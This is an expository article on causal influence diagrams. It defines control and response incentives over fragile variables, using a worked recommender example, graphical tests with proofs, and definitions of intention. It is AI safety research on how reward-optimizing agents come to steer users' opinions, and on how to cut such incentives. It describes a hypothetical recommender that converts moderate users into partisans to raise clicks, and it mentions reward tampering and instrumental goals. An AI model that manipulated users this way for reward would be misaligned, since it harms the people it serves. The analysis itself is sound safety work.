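# Control and Response Incentives over Fragile Variables in Causal Influence Diagrams

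## Causal influence diagrams and what makes a variable fragile

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or articles a user sees. Developers often train such a system by counting each click as reward, which shifts it towards the choices that have earned more clicks. But reading can change people's opinions, and people with different opinions click on different things. The developers probably intended the system to earn reward only by finding posts that suit what its users already think, but it can also earn reward by changing what they think.

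A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem like this one. It shows what an agent (here the recommender) observes, what it can affect and what it is rewarded for. Two tests on the graph indicate whether an optimal agent could have a control incentive, which is a motive to steer a given variable, or a response incentive, which is a motive to let its decision depend on that variable. The tests matter most for fragile variables, such as a user's political opinion. These are parts of the environment that deliberate action easily harms and that nobody can write a good reward for.

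Ronald Howard and James Matheson, among others, developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s as part of decision analysis, to help people choose well. Causal influence diagrams take their account of cause and effect from Judea Pearl's causal models. Three papers from an overlapping group of researchers used the diagrams to predict what a decision-maker will do, rather than to advise one: *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) and *Agent Incentives* (2021). The framework is still in use, and *MONA* (2025) applies its control incentive test to a newer training method.

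### The diagram of the recommender

A CID is a directed acyclic graph, meaning its nodes are joined by arrows and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. It has three kinds of node. A decision node, drawn as a square or rectangle, stands for a choice the agent makes. A utility node, drawn as a diamond in the later papers, stands for a quantity the agent tries to make large. Rounded nodes stand for everything else in the environment that matters to the problem. The 2019 paper calls these chance nodes, and later papers call them structure nodes.

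The recommender's diagram has four nodes. The decision $D$ is the post the recommender shows, and the utility $U$ is the click. The two structure nodes are the user's original opinion $O$ and the user's opinion $X$ after reading the post. The later opinion depends on the original one and on the post ($O \to X$ and $D \to X$), and the click depends on the later opinion and on the post ($X \to U$ and $D \to U$).

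An arrow into a decision, such as $O \to D$, is instead an information link, usually dotted. It means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it decides, and the agent can use no other information. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system's only information link is from the step count on a fitness tracker, so it must use that as a proxy. Most real recommenders likewise have to infer opinions from past behaviour, but in the diagram above, for simplicity, the agent sees the original opinion directly. The agent could not also see $X$ or $U$, because both come after the post and a link from either to $D$ would create a cycle.

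A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow that is present. Because there is no arrow $O \to U$, the user's earlier opinion makes no further difference to the click once the post and the later opinion are fixed. An arrow that is present only allows for a dependence, so the same graph, including $D \to X$, is compatible with a model in which posts never change anyone's mind. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the graph from the model, which adds the actual numbers. The method is appealing because designers seldom have those numbers before they train a system and may not need them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues argue in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the graph alone is often enough to infer important aspects of an agent's incentives.

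### The posts example

A small model makes the remaining definitions concrete. Its numbers are invented and describe no real platform.

A user starts out partisan with probability 0.3 and moderate otherwise. The agent sees this initial opinion and shows the user either a neutral or a partisan post. A partisan post makes any user partisan, while a neutral post leaves the user's opinion unchanged. Any user clicks on a neutral post with probability 0.5. The probability of a click on a partisan post is 0.7 if the user is partisan after seeing it and 0.3 if the user is moderate. The agent's utility is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise.

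A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's decision for each thing it might observe. Here it assigns a post to partisans and a post to moderates, which gives four deterministic policies. An optimal policy maximises expected utility, written $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$ for a policy $\pi$. A policy may also randomise, but in this example that doesn't increase the maximum expected utility. With several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum.

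| Post for partisans | Post for moderates | Expected clicks per user | Users partisan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 0.50 | 30% |
| partisan | neutral | 0.56 | 30% |
| neutral | partisan | 0.64 | 100% |
| partisan | partisan | 0.70 | 100% |

The policy in the last row is the only optimal one. If posts had no effect on opinions, the policy in the second row would be best, since it gives each group the post it likes better. The reward counts only clicks, but because posts do affect opinions, the agent gets more reward by converting the moderates and then collecting clicks at the partisan rate.

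### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

The graph and the click rates are enough to produce that table, but they do not always determine what would have happened to the same user under a different post. The formal definition of a control incentive relies on such a comparison, so Carey and colleagues use a structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"). A SCIM consists of a CID, a function for every node except the decision, and a set of exogenous variables, one for each node, with a probability distribution over them. The exogenous variables are independent of one another and account for all the randomness in the environment. Their values and the decision together determine every other variable.

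In the posts example, one exogenous variable takes the value "partisan" with probability 0.3, and $O$ copies it. $X$ is set deterministically, to "partisan" after a partisan post and to $O$ after a neutral one. The click also depends on a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10. The user clicks on a neutral post if the number is at most 5. On a partisan post, a user who is now partisan clicks if it is at most 7, and a user who is still moderate clicks if it is at most 3. The SCIM specifies no function for the decision because the agent's policy supplies it. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary causal model in Pearl's sense.

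The choice of functions is an assumption that affects the model's counterfactuals. Suppose a moderate has clicked on a neutral post. In the model just described, the same person would certainly have clicked on a partisan post, because their draw was at most 5, and a partisan post, which would have made them partisan, gets a click for any draw up to 7. Another SCIM could give each kind of post its own independent draw. Every click rate would stay the same, but the probability that this person would have clicked on the partisan post would be 0.7. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the example of a sprinkler and a lawn to show that two models can give the same result for every intervention and still give different answers to a counterfactual question.

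An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Under $do(X = \text{moderate})$, the user ends up moderate whatever the post, so the optimal policy, which shows everyone a partisan post, gets 0.3 clicks per user instead of 0.7. The value that another variable takes under an intervention is its potential response, written with a subscript. For example, $U_x$ is the click under $do(X = x)$.

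Setting a variable differs from learning its value. If the agent shows everyone neutral posts and we learn that a user is partisan after seeing them, we can conclude that the user was partisan to begin with. If we instead make the user partisan with $do(X = \text{partisan})$, the probability that the user started out partisan is still 0.3, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it.

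Interventions on the decision work in the same way. $X_d$ is the opinion the user would hold after post $d$; for a user who starts out moderate, $X_{\text{neutral}}$ is "moderate" and $X_{\text{partisan}}$ is "partisan". A nested counterfactual puts one potential response inside another. $U_{X_d}$ is the value $U$ would take if $X$ had the value it would have under decision $d$, but the actual decision stayed the same. The exogenous variables keep the same values throughout, so the comparison is about the same user. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects attendance and, partly through attendance, test scores. Their nested counterfactual is the score students would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

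When the optimal policy shows a moderate user a partisan post, the user becomes partisan and clicks with probability 0.7. To find the expected value of $U_{X_{\text{neutral}}}$, we keep the partisan post but give the user the opinion that a neutral post would have left in place, which is moderate. The probability of a click then falls to 0.3, so 0.4 of the 0.7 depends on the change of opinion. Without that change, a neutral post would do better with this user, at 0.5, so the policy shows the partisan post only because it changes the user's opinion. For a user who was already partisan, $X_{\text{neutral}}$ is "partisan" anyway and the probability stays at 0.7. Averaged over all users, expected clicks fall from 0.70 to 0.42. The definition of a control incentive requires a difference of this kind under every optimal policy.

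Critics of nested counterfactuals object, as Carey reports, that identifying them takes assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. Carey calls such queries "cross-world" because they mix incompatible interventions. The calculation above, for instance, needs a user who has read the partisan post but holds the opinion of someone who has not. The posts example also has a practical problem, because every reader of a partisan post becomes partisan. A log of posts, opinions and clicks would contain nobody who read one and stayed moderate, so the figure of 0.3 could not be estimated from any amount of such data. The example assumes this figure, but a designer with a real platform would have to get it from a model of users and trust that model.

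### What makes a variable fragile

The formalism does not distinguish opinions from other variables. If $X$ were page-loading speed, and the agent could raise it by choosing lighter posts, the graph could look the same and the agent might have just as strong a reason to steer $X$, though hardly anyone would mind.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the environment "delicate state" if it is both subtle and manipulable, and a fragile variable is a variable of that kind. Subtle means that it is hard to specify a reward for. Manipulable means that it is vulnerable to motivated action, so an agent that deliberately acts on it can easily bring about a bad outcome. The problem arises only when both properties are present. A recommender can easily run up a large bandwidth bill, but the designer may know exactly what bandwidth is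 worth and can subtract its cost from the agent's reward, whereas there is no comparable figure to subtract for a change in a user's political opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish five reasons a variable can be subtle. Its values may be *not ordered*. For example, there may be no defensible ranking of political views, or it may be unethical to build one into a machine. Values may also be *vague*, meaning that a ranking exists but the designers can't be relied on to describe it. A user's wellbeing is plausibly vague, since most people agree that it can be better or worse, but few would trust an engineering team's formula for it. Much work on learning rewards from human feedback tries to solve the vague case directly, by getting a better description of what people want.

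The other three reasons can apply even when the designers know what they want. A reward can be *unenforceable*. If the variable is the physical implementation of the reward function, designers can penalize tampering with it, but an agent that has tampered successfully may also have removed the penalty. Rewarding the variable can be *illegal*. For example, a trading system that deliberately moves the market price of an asset may be committing market manipulation. The reason can also be *structural*, where designers leave a variable out of the reward because of its role in a larger system. For instance, one agent's performance score may be an input to another agent, and the score is useful only while the first agent does not try to influence it directly. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a legal system, which may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

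Farquhar and colleagues point out that leaving a fragile variable out of the reward is not enough when the variable interacts with other parts of the environment that the reward depends on. The reward in the posts example omits opinions, but the optimal agent still converts every moderate. Clicks depend on opinions, so rewarding clicks indirectly rewards certain opinions.

The designer has to decide which variables are fragile, because the graph does not settle it. Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment with a recommender simulation taken from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They treat users' preferences as fragile but users' loyalty, meaning how often they come back, as an ordinary variable, on the assumption that there is nothing wrong with building loyalty through good service. Someone who worries about compulsive use might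 well treat loyalty as fragile too. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice as a complicated ethical decision.

The paper ties the word "deliberate" to incentives, so it can apply to a recommender even if the system has no inner life and doesn't deliberate about anything. If an agent has an incentive to control a variable and does influence it, the influence counts as intentional, whatever algorithm produced it. In this sense, the optimal policy in the posts example converts moderates deliberately, because converting them is how it achieves high reward.

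A fragile variable is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. The box is therefore both manipulable and stable. They draw a parallel with the distinction in computing between safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns attackers. Requiring people to type out a full command before deleting a code repository prevents most accidental deletions but does not stop someone determined to delete it.

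Stability matters because removing an agent's incentive to control a variable does not stop the agent from affecting it. If the variable is stable, the remaining influence will probably do little damage, but if it is unstable, removing the incentive may achieve very little. A single example of ordinary behaviour with bad results shows that a variable is unstable, whereas proving that one is stable looks hard. Stability is also a matter of degree, since enough random fumbling would eventually open even the puzzle box. The paper hypothesises that political beliefs are fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions.

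In the posts example, the reader's opinion is unstable because a partisan post makes its reader partisan, whatever the reason for showing it. An agent that picked posts by tossing a coin would have no aim, but it would still raise the share of partisans from 30% to 65%.

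## When an optimal agent is motivated to steer a fragile variable

### Value of control

One way to find out whether an agent has a motive to steer a variable is to suppose that it could set the variable directly, and then work out whether it would gain. A variable that passes this test has positive value of control, a notion from decision analysis. For the reader's opinion $X$ in the posts example, the condition is

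$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}].$$

The left side is the most the agent can earn with $X$'s current function. On the right side, the agent also chooses $g^X$, a new function for $X$ that may use only $X$'s existing inputs.

In a version of the example where posts never change anyone's opinion, the best policy shows partisan posts to partisans and neutral posts to moderates, and averages 0.56 clicks per user. If the agent could also set opinions, it would make everyone partisan, show everyone partisan posts and average 0.70. The opinion therefore has positive value of control, even though the agent cannot affect it in this version.

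Carey and colleagues make the same point with a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not cause it. Everitt and colleagues had used this kind of test in their 2019 paper, under the name "intervention incentive". The control incentive corrects the test's overstatement by accounting for what the agent can influence.

With the original numbers, value of control errs in the opposite direction, because it is zero even though the agent steers the user's opinion. The agent can already make any user partisan by showing a partisan post, so direct control over opinions would not raise its 0.70 clicks per user. Value of control measures how much the agent would gain from more control, so it does not show whether the agent will use the control it already has to steer a fragile variable.

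*Agent Incentives* also proves a graphical test for value of control. A graph admits positive value of control for $X$ exactly when a directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node in the minimal reduction. The minimal reduction is the graph after removing the arrows into the decision from observations that the graph's structure makes useless. The path is necessary because some optimal policy ignores those observations. Under that policy, a variable with no remaining path to utility cannot affect the agent's utility, whatever function determines the variable's value.

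For the converse, the proof constructs a model for any given path. If the path avoids the decision, $X$ is normally 0 and each later node copies the one before it, so setting $X$ to 1 raises utility from 0 to 1. If the path runs through the decision, setting $X$ improves the agent's information, much as removing a lens cap helps an agent that relies on a camera.

In the posts diagram, every node except the decision passes this test, including the user's original opinion $O$, which is already settled when the agent chooses a post.

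### The definition of a control incentive

A control incentive depends only on values that $X$ would take under decisions open to the agent. Carey and colleagues define it for a SCIM with one decision. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are an observed context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ with positive probability and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D].$$

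The context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ consists of the values of everything the agent observes. The right-hand side is the policy's expected utility in that context. The left-hand side is the expected utility if the agent made the same decision but $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$. Statisticians call the difference a natural indirect effect and use it to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

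The left-hand side is the nested counterfactual computed earlier for the posts example. With a neutral post as the alternative, it is 0.3 for a moderate user, while the right-hand side is 0.7, so there is a control incentive on the user's opinion. For a user who is already partisan, both sides are 0.7, so the incentive comes entirely from moderate users.

The requirement that the inequality hold under *every* optimal policy matters when policies tie. Suppose neutral posts were as attractive as partisan ones, so that any user clicked on them with probability 0.7. All four policies would then earn 0.70. One of them shows everyone neutral posts and gets the same clicks whatever its users think, so there is no control incentive. But two of the four still make every user partisan, and the definition does not guarantee that training would avoid them. An agent without a control incentive can do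 as well as possible without using the variable, but it may still use it.

The inequality sign also allows a difference in either direction. If converting a moderate made them less likely to click on the partisan post, the left-hand side would be larger than the right, and there would still be a control incentive under the definition. This case matters for the comparison with intention below.

Two later texts, *Agent Incentives* and Carey's thesis, instead fix a context first and then define a control incentive *in that context*, which exists if the inequality holds there for all optimal policies. Under this definition, the posts example has an incentive in the moderate context but not in the partisan one. This version is more useful to a designer who wants to know which users are at risk. Neither text quantifies $d$, but the condition has to be read as "for some $d$", because the two sides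 are equal whenever $d$ is the decision the policy actually makes.

Fixing the context first does not change whether a model has a control incentive somewhere, because what a policy does in one context does not limit what it does in another. If every context had an optimal policy that did not use $X$ there, we could combine these policies into one that is optimal in every context and never uses $X$.

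Carey also extends the definition from single variables to sets, which can matter when a fragile part of the environment has several components. Suppose users start out moderate on both taxes and immigration, and click if they are partisan on either. A partisan post makes them partisan on both, and a neutral post leaves their views unchanged, so the optimal agent shows partisan posts. Restoring a user's old view on only one issue would not prevent the click, so neither opinion has a control incentive by itself. Restoring both would prevent it, so the pair does have a control incentive, which a designer would miss by checking each opinion separately.

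The full name is instrumental control incentive because controlling the variable is a means to utility. Carey intends the concept as a formal version of the "instrumental goals" discussed in AI safety. For example, Steve Omohundro hypothesized in 2008 that advanced AI systems with many different objectives would try to survive and acquire resources.

### The graphical test and its proof

A single-decision CID admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if its graph has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$, written $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$. In the posts diagram, the path $D \to X \to U$ passes through the later opinion, so the diagram admits a control incentive on that variable. No path from the decision passes through the original opinion, so the diagram admits no control incentive on it. The diagram also admits a control incentive on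 the click, as expected, since the agent's task is to produce clicks.

To prove that the test is sound, suppose that no such path exists. Then either no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, or none leads from $X$ to a utility node, because otherwise we could join the two paths end to end. Fix any policy and any setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables.

If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, the functions that determine $X$ don't take the decision as an input, directly or indirectly, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every $d$. Setting $X$ to the value it already has changes nothing downstream, so $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

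If instead no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, then changing $X$ never changes utility, so $U_x(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every value $x$. Setting $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$ again gives $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

The two quantities are equal for every $\varepsilon$, so their expectations are equal in every context and there is no control incentive. The argument does not require the policy to be optimal, so a badly trained agent in the same environment would also gain nothing through $X$.

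Completeness means that whenever the path does exist, some model with that graph has the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove it by building one. Label the nodes along the path

$$D = Z_0 \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_n = U,$$

with $X$ somewhere among them. Let every variable take the value 0 or 1. Each node on the path after $D$ copies its predecessor, and every node off the path is always 0. The graph permits this because an arrow allows a dependence without requiring one.

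In this model, utility equals the decision, so every optimal policy chooses $D = 1$ in the only context that can occur, and earns 1. If the decision were $d = 0$ instead, then $X$ would be 0 and the later nodes would copy that value to $U$. So $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_0}] = 0$ while $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] = 1$, which means there is a control incentive on $X$.

In the posts diagram, the construction describes a population of users who all start out moderate, adopt the slant of whatever they read, and click if and only if they have become partisan. The proof does not require such users to be realistic.

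### What "admits" allows a designer to conclude

In practice, the theorem is more useful for ruling out a control incentive than for establishing one. If there is no path, no model with that graph has a control incentive, and the designer can know this without click rates or other measurements. Finding a path shows only that the graph allows one. For example, the version of the posts example in which posts never change opinions has the same graph as the original but no control incentive.

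Because the test is complete, every path it identifies has some model in which the incentive exists. No other test based only on the graph could therefore correctly rule out the incentive for more variables. A designer who finds a path but suspects that the incentive is absent needs numerical details of the model or further assumptions to settle the matter.

Carey treats how often a path comes with an actual incentive as an open question, and suggests that the answer might resemble a known result about statistical dependence. In almost all models, variables that a graph allows to be dependent are dependent. If something similar held for control incentives, a path would be strong evidence that an incentive exists, but no evidence that the incentive is large. The diagram would be the same whether an agent got 0.4 of its 0.7 clicks from converting users or only a millionth of a click.

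A missing path rules out a control incentive only if the diagram is causally correct, and a good fit to data does not establish that. In the posts example, no reader of a partisan post stays moderate, so the post alone predicts the click rate. A designer could delete the arrow $X \to U$ and let clicks depend only on the post. The new model would predict the same opinions and clicks as the old one under every policy, but its graph would show no control incentive on opinions.

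The two models' predictions differ only for interventions on the opinion itself, such as keeping someone moderate while they read a partisan post. The click rate is then 0.3 in the original model and still 0.7 in the new one. *Agent Incentives* uses a similar pair of diagrams in an appendix to argue that incentive analysis needs arrows with a full causal meaning, which earlier work on influence diagrams did not require.

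The theorem covers a single decision, whereas a real recommender chooses many posts in a row. Carey illustrates the difficulty with a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. The agent has a control incentive on the second digit if its policy enters 9 first, but not if it enters 8 first, because then no second digit will open the lock. So the policy at one decision can affect whether there is an incentive at another. The test can still rule incentives out. If we treat every other decision as a chance event and find no path from the remaining decision through the variable to utility, then no choice of policy for the other decisions can create a control incentive at this one.

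### Cutting the path with predicted clicks

The path through the reader's opinion has two arrows, $D \to X$ and $X \to U$, and removing either would remove the control incentive. Carey and colleagues see little that a designer can do about $D \to X$, the influence of posts on people, but the designer chooses the objective, which determines whether $X \to U$ is present.

One proposal is to reward the agent for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a model of the user's original opinion to make the prediction. The prediction depends on the post and that model, and the later opinion affects neither. Posts still change opinions in the new diagram, but no arrow leads from the changed opinion to the reward.

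With the numbers from the posts example, an accurate model would predict that an initially moderate user clicks on a partisan post with probability 0.3, because it evaluates the post as if the user stayed moderate. It would predict 0.7 for a partisan user shown a partisan post and 0.5 for any user shown a neutral post.

| Post for partisans | Post for moderates | Actual clicks per user | Predicted clicks per user |
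|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| partisan | neutral | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| neutral | partisan | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| partisan | partisan | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The policy that converts everyone now ranks third instead of first. The best policy gives each group the post it already prefers, and the share of partisans stays at 30%. As *Agent Incentives* points out, the agent still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still has a reason to find posts that suit its users. The change reduces actual clicks by a fifth, from 0.70 to 0.56 per user.

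The prediction must leave out the post's own effect on the reader, but a click model trained on users already influenced by posts may include it. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the agent may make the same decisions as before if it has an incentive to control a proxy that moves together with the fragile variable, even though the graph shows no control incentive on the fragile variable itself.

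Carey's thesis replaces predicted clicks with "hypothetical clicks", the clicks a user would give after viewing inert content that did not change their preferences. In the posts example, a neutral post is inert, so hypothetical clicks have the same expected values as the predicted clicks in the table. The two could differ for users whose opinions shift on their own, because a model of the original opinion would go out of date. Hypothetical clicks are counterfactual and nobody can observe them, but Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who show that under certain assumptions one can infer these clicks from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour over long sequences of interaction. Farquhar and colleagues classify the fixed preference model as an instance of a general method for cutting paths through fragile variables.

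### Control incentives and intention

Farquhar and colleagues count influence under a control incentive as intentional, following a definition of intention that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Ward and colleagues developed this line of work further in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Carey restates the shared idea in terms of SCIMs so that it can be compared with the control incentive.

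Suppose an agent follows policy $\pi^*$ when it could have followed a worse policy $\pi'$. To find out whether it intended to influence $X$, imagine that $X$ were guaranteed to turn out as it does under $\pi^*$, whatever the agent did. If $\pi'$ would then do at least as well as $\pi^*$ actually does, the effect on $X$ accounts for the agent's choice. Carey calls this *additive* intent, because it gives the worse policy an effect that it lacked:

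$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{X_{\pi^*}}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

He also defines a *subtractive* version, which takes the effect away from the better policy and checks whether its advantage disappears:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_{\pi'}}] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

Both definitions extend to sets of variables, and count only sets from which nothing can be dropped.

Carey proves that a graph admits additive or subtractive intent to influence $X$ exactly when it admits a control incentive on $X$, which is when there is a directed path from the decision through $X$ to utility. If the diagram is right, an objective that leaves no such path therefore rules out the control incentive and both kinds of intent.

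They can differ in particular models. The table below gives four invented sets of click rates for an initially moderate user. In each set, the optimal policy shows this user a partisan post, which converts the user, and the alternative is a neutral post. The columns for an unchanged or changed opinion include combinations that only a nested counterfactual can describe.

| Case | Partisan post, converted | Partisan post, still moderate | Neutral post, still moderate | Neutral post, converted | Control incentive | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
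|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans click on anything | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Posts example | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| Conversion helps a little | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| Conversion reduces clicks | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no | no |

When partisans click on any post, all three give the same result. The agent shows the partisan post only to make the user partisan, and if the user were certain to become partisan anyway, a neutral post would work equally well.

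There is no additive intent in the original posts example, which is surprising because the agent would not show moderates partisan posts if they stayed moderate. Even if every user were certain to become partisan, the agent would still need partisan posts to get the higher click rate. The three alternative policies would earn 0.50, 0.56 and 0.64, the same as they earn without that certainty, and all less than 0.70. Considering the opinion together with other variables does not establish intent either, because every larger set that satisfies the condition contains the click or the decision, each of which satisfies it alone.

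The agent has subtractive intent, because without the conversion the partisan post would earn 0.3, less than the 0.5 for a neutral one. Farquhar and colleagues assume that a control incentive implies an intention, but in this example that holds only under the subtractive definition. Carey reports that the definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues are equivalent to the additive definition.

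In the third case the agent would have shown the partisan post anyway, because it beats the neutral one even when the user stays moderate. Converting the user adds 0.1 to the click rate, which is enough for a control incentive but does not explain the agent's choice. The 2015 account of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues is also more selective than the control incentive. *Agent Incentives* describes it as covering only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does, but objects that the definition is not properly formalised and may not apply to every diagram.

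In the last case, which fits ordinary language least well, the conversion reduces the agent's clicks, and the agent shows the partisan post despite that effect. Few people would say that it was trying to convert anyone. It still has a control incentive, because the definition covers any difference that the effect on $X$ makes to utility, whether a gain or a loss. This makes the control incentive the more cautious measure for a designer checking on a fragile variable, but it would be too broad for deciding whether to blame an agent for what it did, which is one of the uses Carey has in mind for intention.

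Carey also points out that a control incentive depends on the actual environment, whereas intention depends on the agent's beliefs about it. A recommender that wrongly believes its posts convert people could intend to convert them even though no control incentive exists. Conversely, if its posts do convert people but its model of users omits this effect, there could be a control incentive without any intention. A designer who wants to use the graph to rule out intention therefore needs a diagram that matches the agent's beliefs about the environment.

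## When an optimal agent is motivated to monitor a fragile variable

An agent has a response incentive on a variable if its decision must depend on that variable to be optimal. The agent may observe the variable directly or infer it from something else, as a recommender infers opinions from past clicks. Either way, the variable can influence the decision only through what the agent observes, so the graphical test starts by identifying which observations could be useful.

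### Useful observations and d-separation

*Agent Incentives* uses the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades with a model. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects their education, and their education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's decision $D$ is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and the actual one:

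$$\text{race} \to \text{high school} \to \text{education} \to \text{grade} \to \text{accuracy} \leftarrow D.$$

The model sees two things about each applicant, so there are information links to $D$ from high school and from gender.

An observation is useful only if it carries information about utility that the agent does not already have. A rule called d-separation shows from the graph where this is possible. It looks at every path between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point, and classes the path as open or closed given what is already known. The arrows can meet at a node in three ways:

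- In a chain, $A \to B \to C$, the path is open until we learn $B$. For example, race helps to predict an applicant's education, but not once we know the high school.
- In a fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, the path is also open until we learn $B$.
- In a collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, the path is closed until we learn $B$ or something downstream of $B$.

A path is open only if it is open at every node on it. A set of known variables d-separates two other variables if it leaves no open path between them. The two variables are then independent, given the known ones, in every model with that graph.

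Colliders are the least intuitive case. Suppose a platform scrambles its record of a user's opinion $O$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. It draws a key $K$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and stores the product $C = K \cdot O$. The graph is $K \to C \leftarrow O$. Nobody can infer the opinion from the key alone, which is random, or from the stored record alone, which is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ whatever the opinion. But anyone who has both can multiply them to recover the opinion exactly.

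An observation $W$ is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision:

$$W \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}_D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{W\}.$$

Otherwise it is requisite. In the grade example, high school is requisite because the path through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender is nonrequisite because its path through $D$ to accuracy is closed, since $D$ is known. Knowing $D$ opens the collider between gender and high school, but that path is closed at high school, which is also known.

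The minimal reduction is the diagram with the information links from all nonrequisite observations deleted. In this example, it lacks the link from gender but keeps the link from high school.

### Requisite and material observations

An observation is *material* if the agent's maximum expected utility would fall without it. This depends on the model, whereas the graph alone determines whether an observation is requisite. A nonrequisite observation is never material, and every requisite observation is material in at least one model with the same graph.

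That second claim needs its own proof, because an observation can help to predict utility without helping the agent to choose. If partisans clicked on every post slightly more often than moderates did, users' opinions would help to predict clicks. But the agent would gain nothing from knowing those opinions if the same post were best for both groups. According to *Agent Incentives*, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen overlooked this possibility in an attempted proof in 1999.

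The two notions also differ when observations duplicate each other. Suppose the university's model receives the name of the high school in two data fields. Neither field is material, since the other provides the same information, but deleting both would worsen the model's predictions. Both fields are requisite, because the graph allows each to contain its own errors. A designer can safely delete all nonrequisite observations at once, but not all immaterial ones.

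### The response incentive and its test

A policy responds to a variable $X$ if there is an intervention $do(X = x)$ and a setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

A policy responds to $X$ if changing $X$ would change the decision in at least one case. There is a response incentive on $X$ if *every* optimal policy responds to it.

Carey and colleagues return to their example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive because the lecturer knows it and it matters to the choice. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper have no response incentive because the lecturer knows them but they are irrelevant to the choice. Student illness has none either because, although it would be relevant, the lecturer cannot know about it in advance.

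As with control incentives, Carey extends the definition to sets of variables. For the two data fields, some optimal policy ignores the first field and another ignores the second, so neither field alone has a response incentive. The pair has one because no optimal policy ignores both.

A single-decision CID admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to the decision. In the grade example, the reduction keeps the path from race through high school to $D$, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. It admits none on gender, because the reduction removes gender's only link to the decision, and none on education, which had no path to the decision even before the reduction.

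### Why the test is correct

To prove that the test is sound, suppose that the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to $D$. We need to find one optimal policy that does not respond to $X$. Let $R$ be the set of requisite observations and $N$ the set of nonrequisite ones.

We first show that the members of $N$, which are individually useless, are also useless together, meaning that $D$ and $R$ d-separate all of $N$ from the utility nodes downstream of $D$. Suppose instead that some path from one of these utility nodes to $N$ is open given $D$ and $R$. The segment from the utility node to the first member of $N$ on the path contains no other member of $N$, so conditioning on the others could not block it. That first member would then have an open path to the utility node given $D$ and all the other observations, which contradicts the assumption that it is nonrequisite.

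So for every decision $d$, and all values $r$ and $n$ that can occur together,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_d \mid r, n] = \mathbb{E}[U_d \mid r],$$

where $U$ is the total utility downstream of the decision. The agent cannot affect any other utility, so we can ignore it. Now take a policy that looks only at $r$ and picks a decision that maximises the right-hand side. The same decision maximises the left-hand side, so a policy that also used $n$ could not do better, and this policy is optimal.

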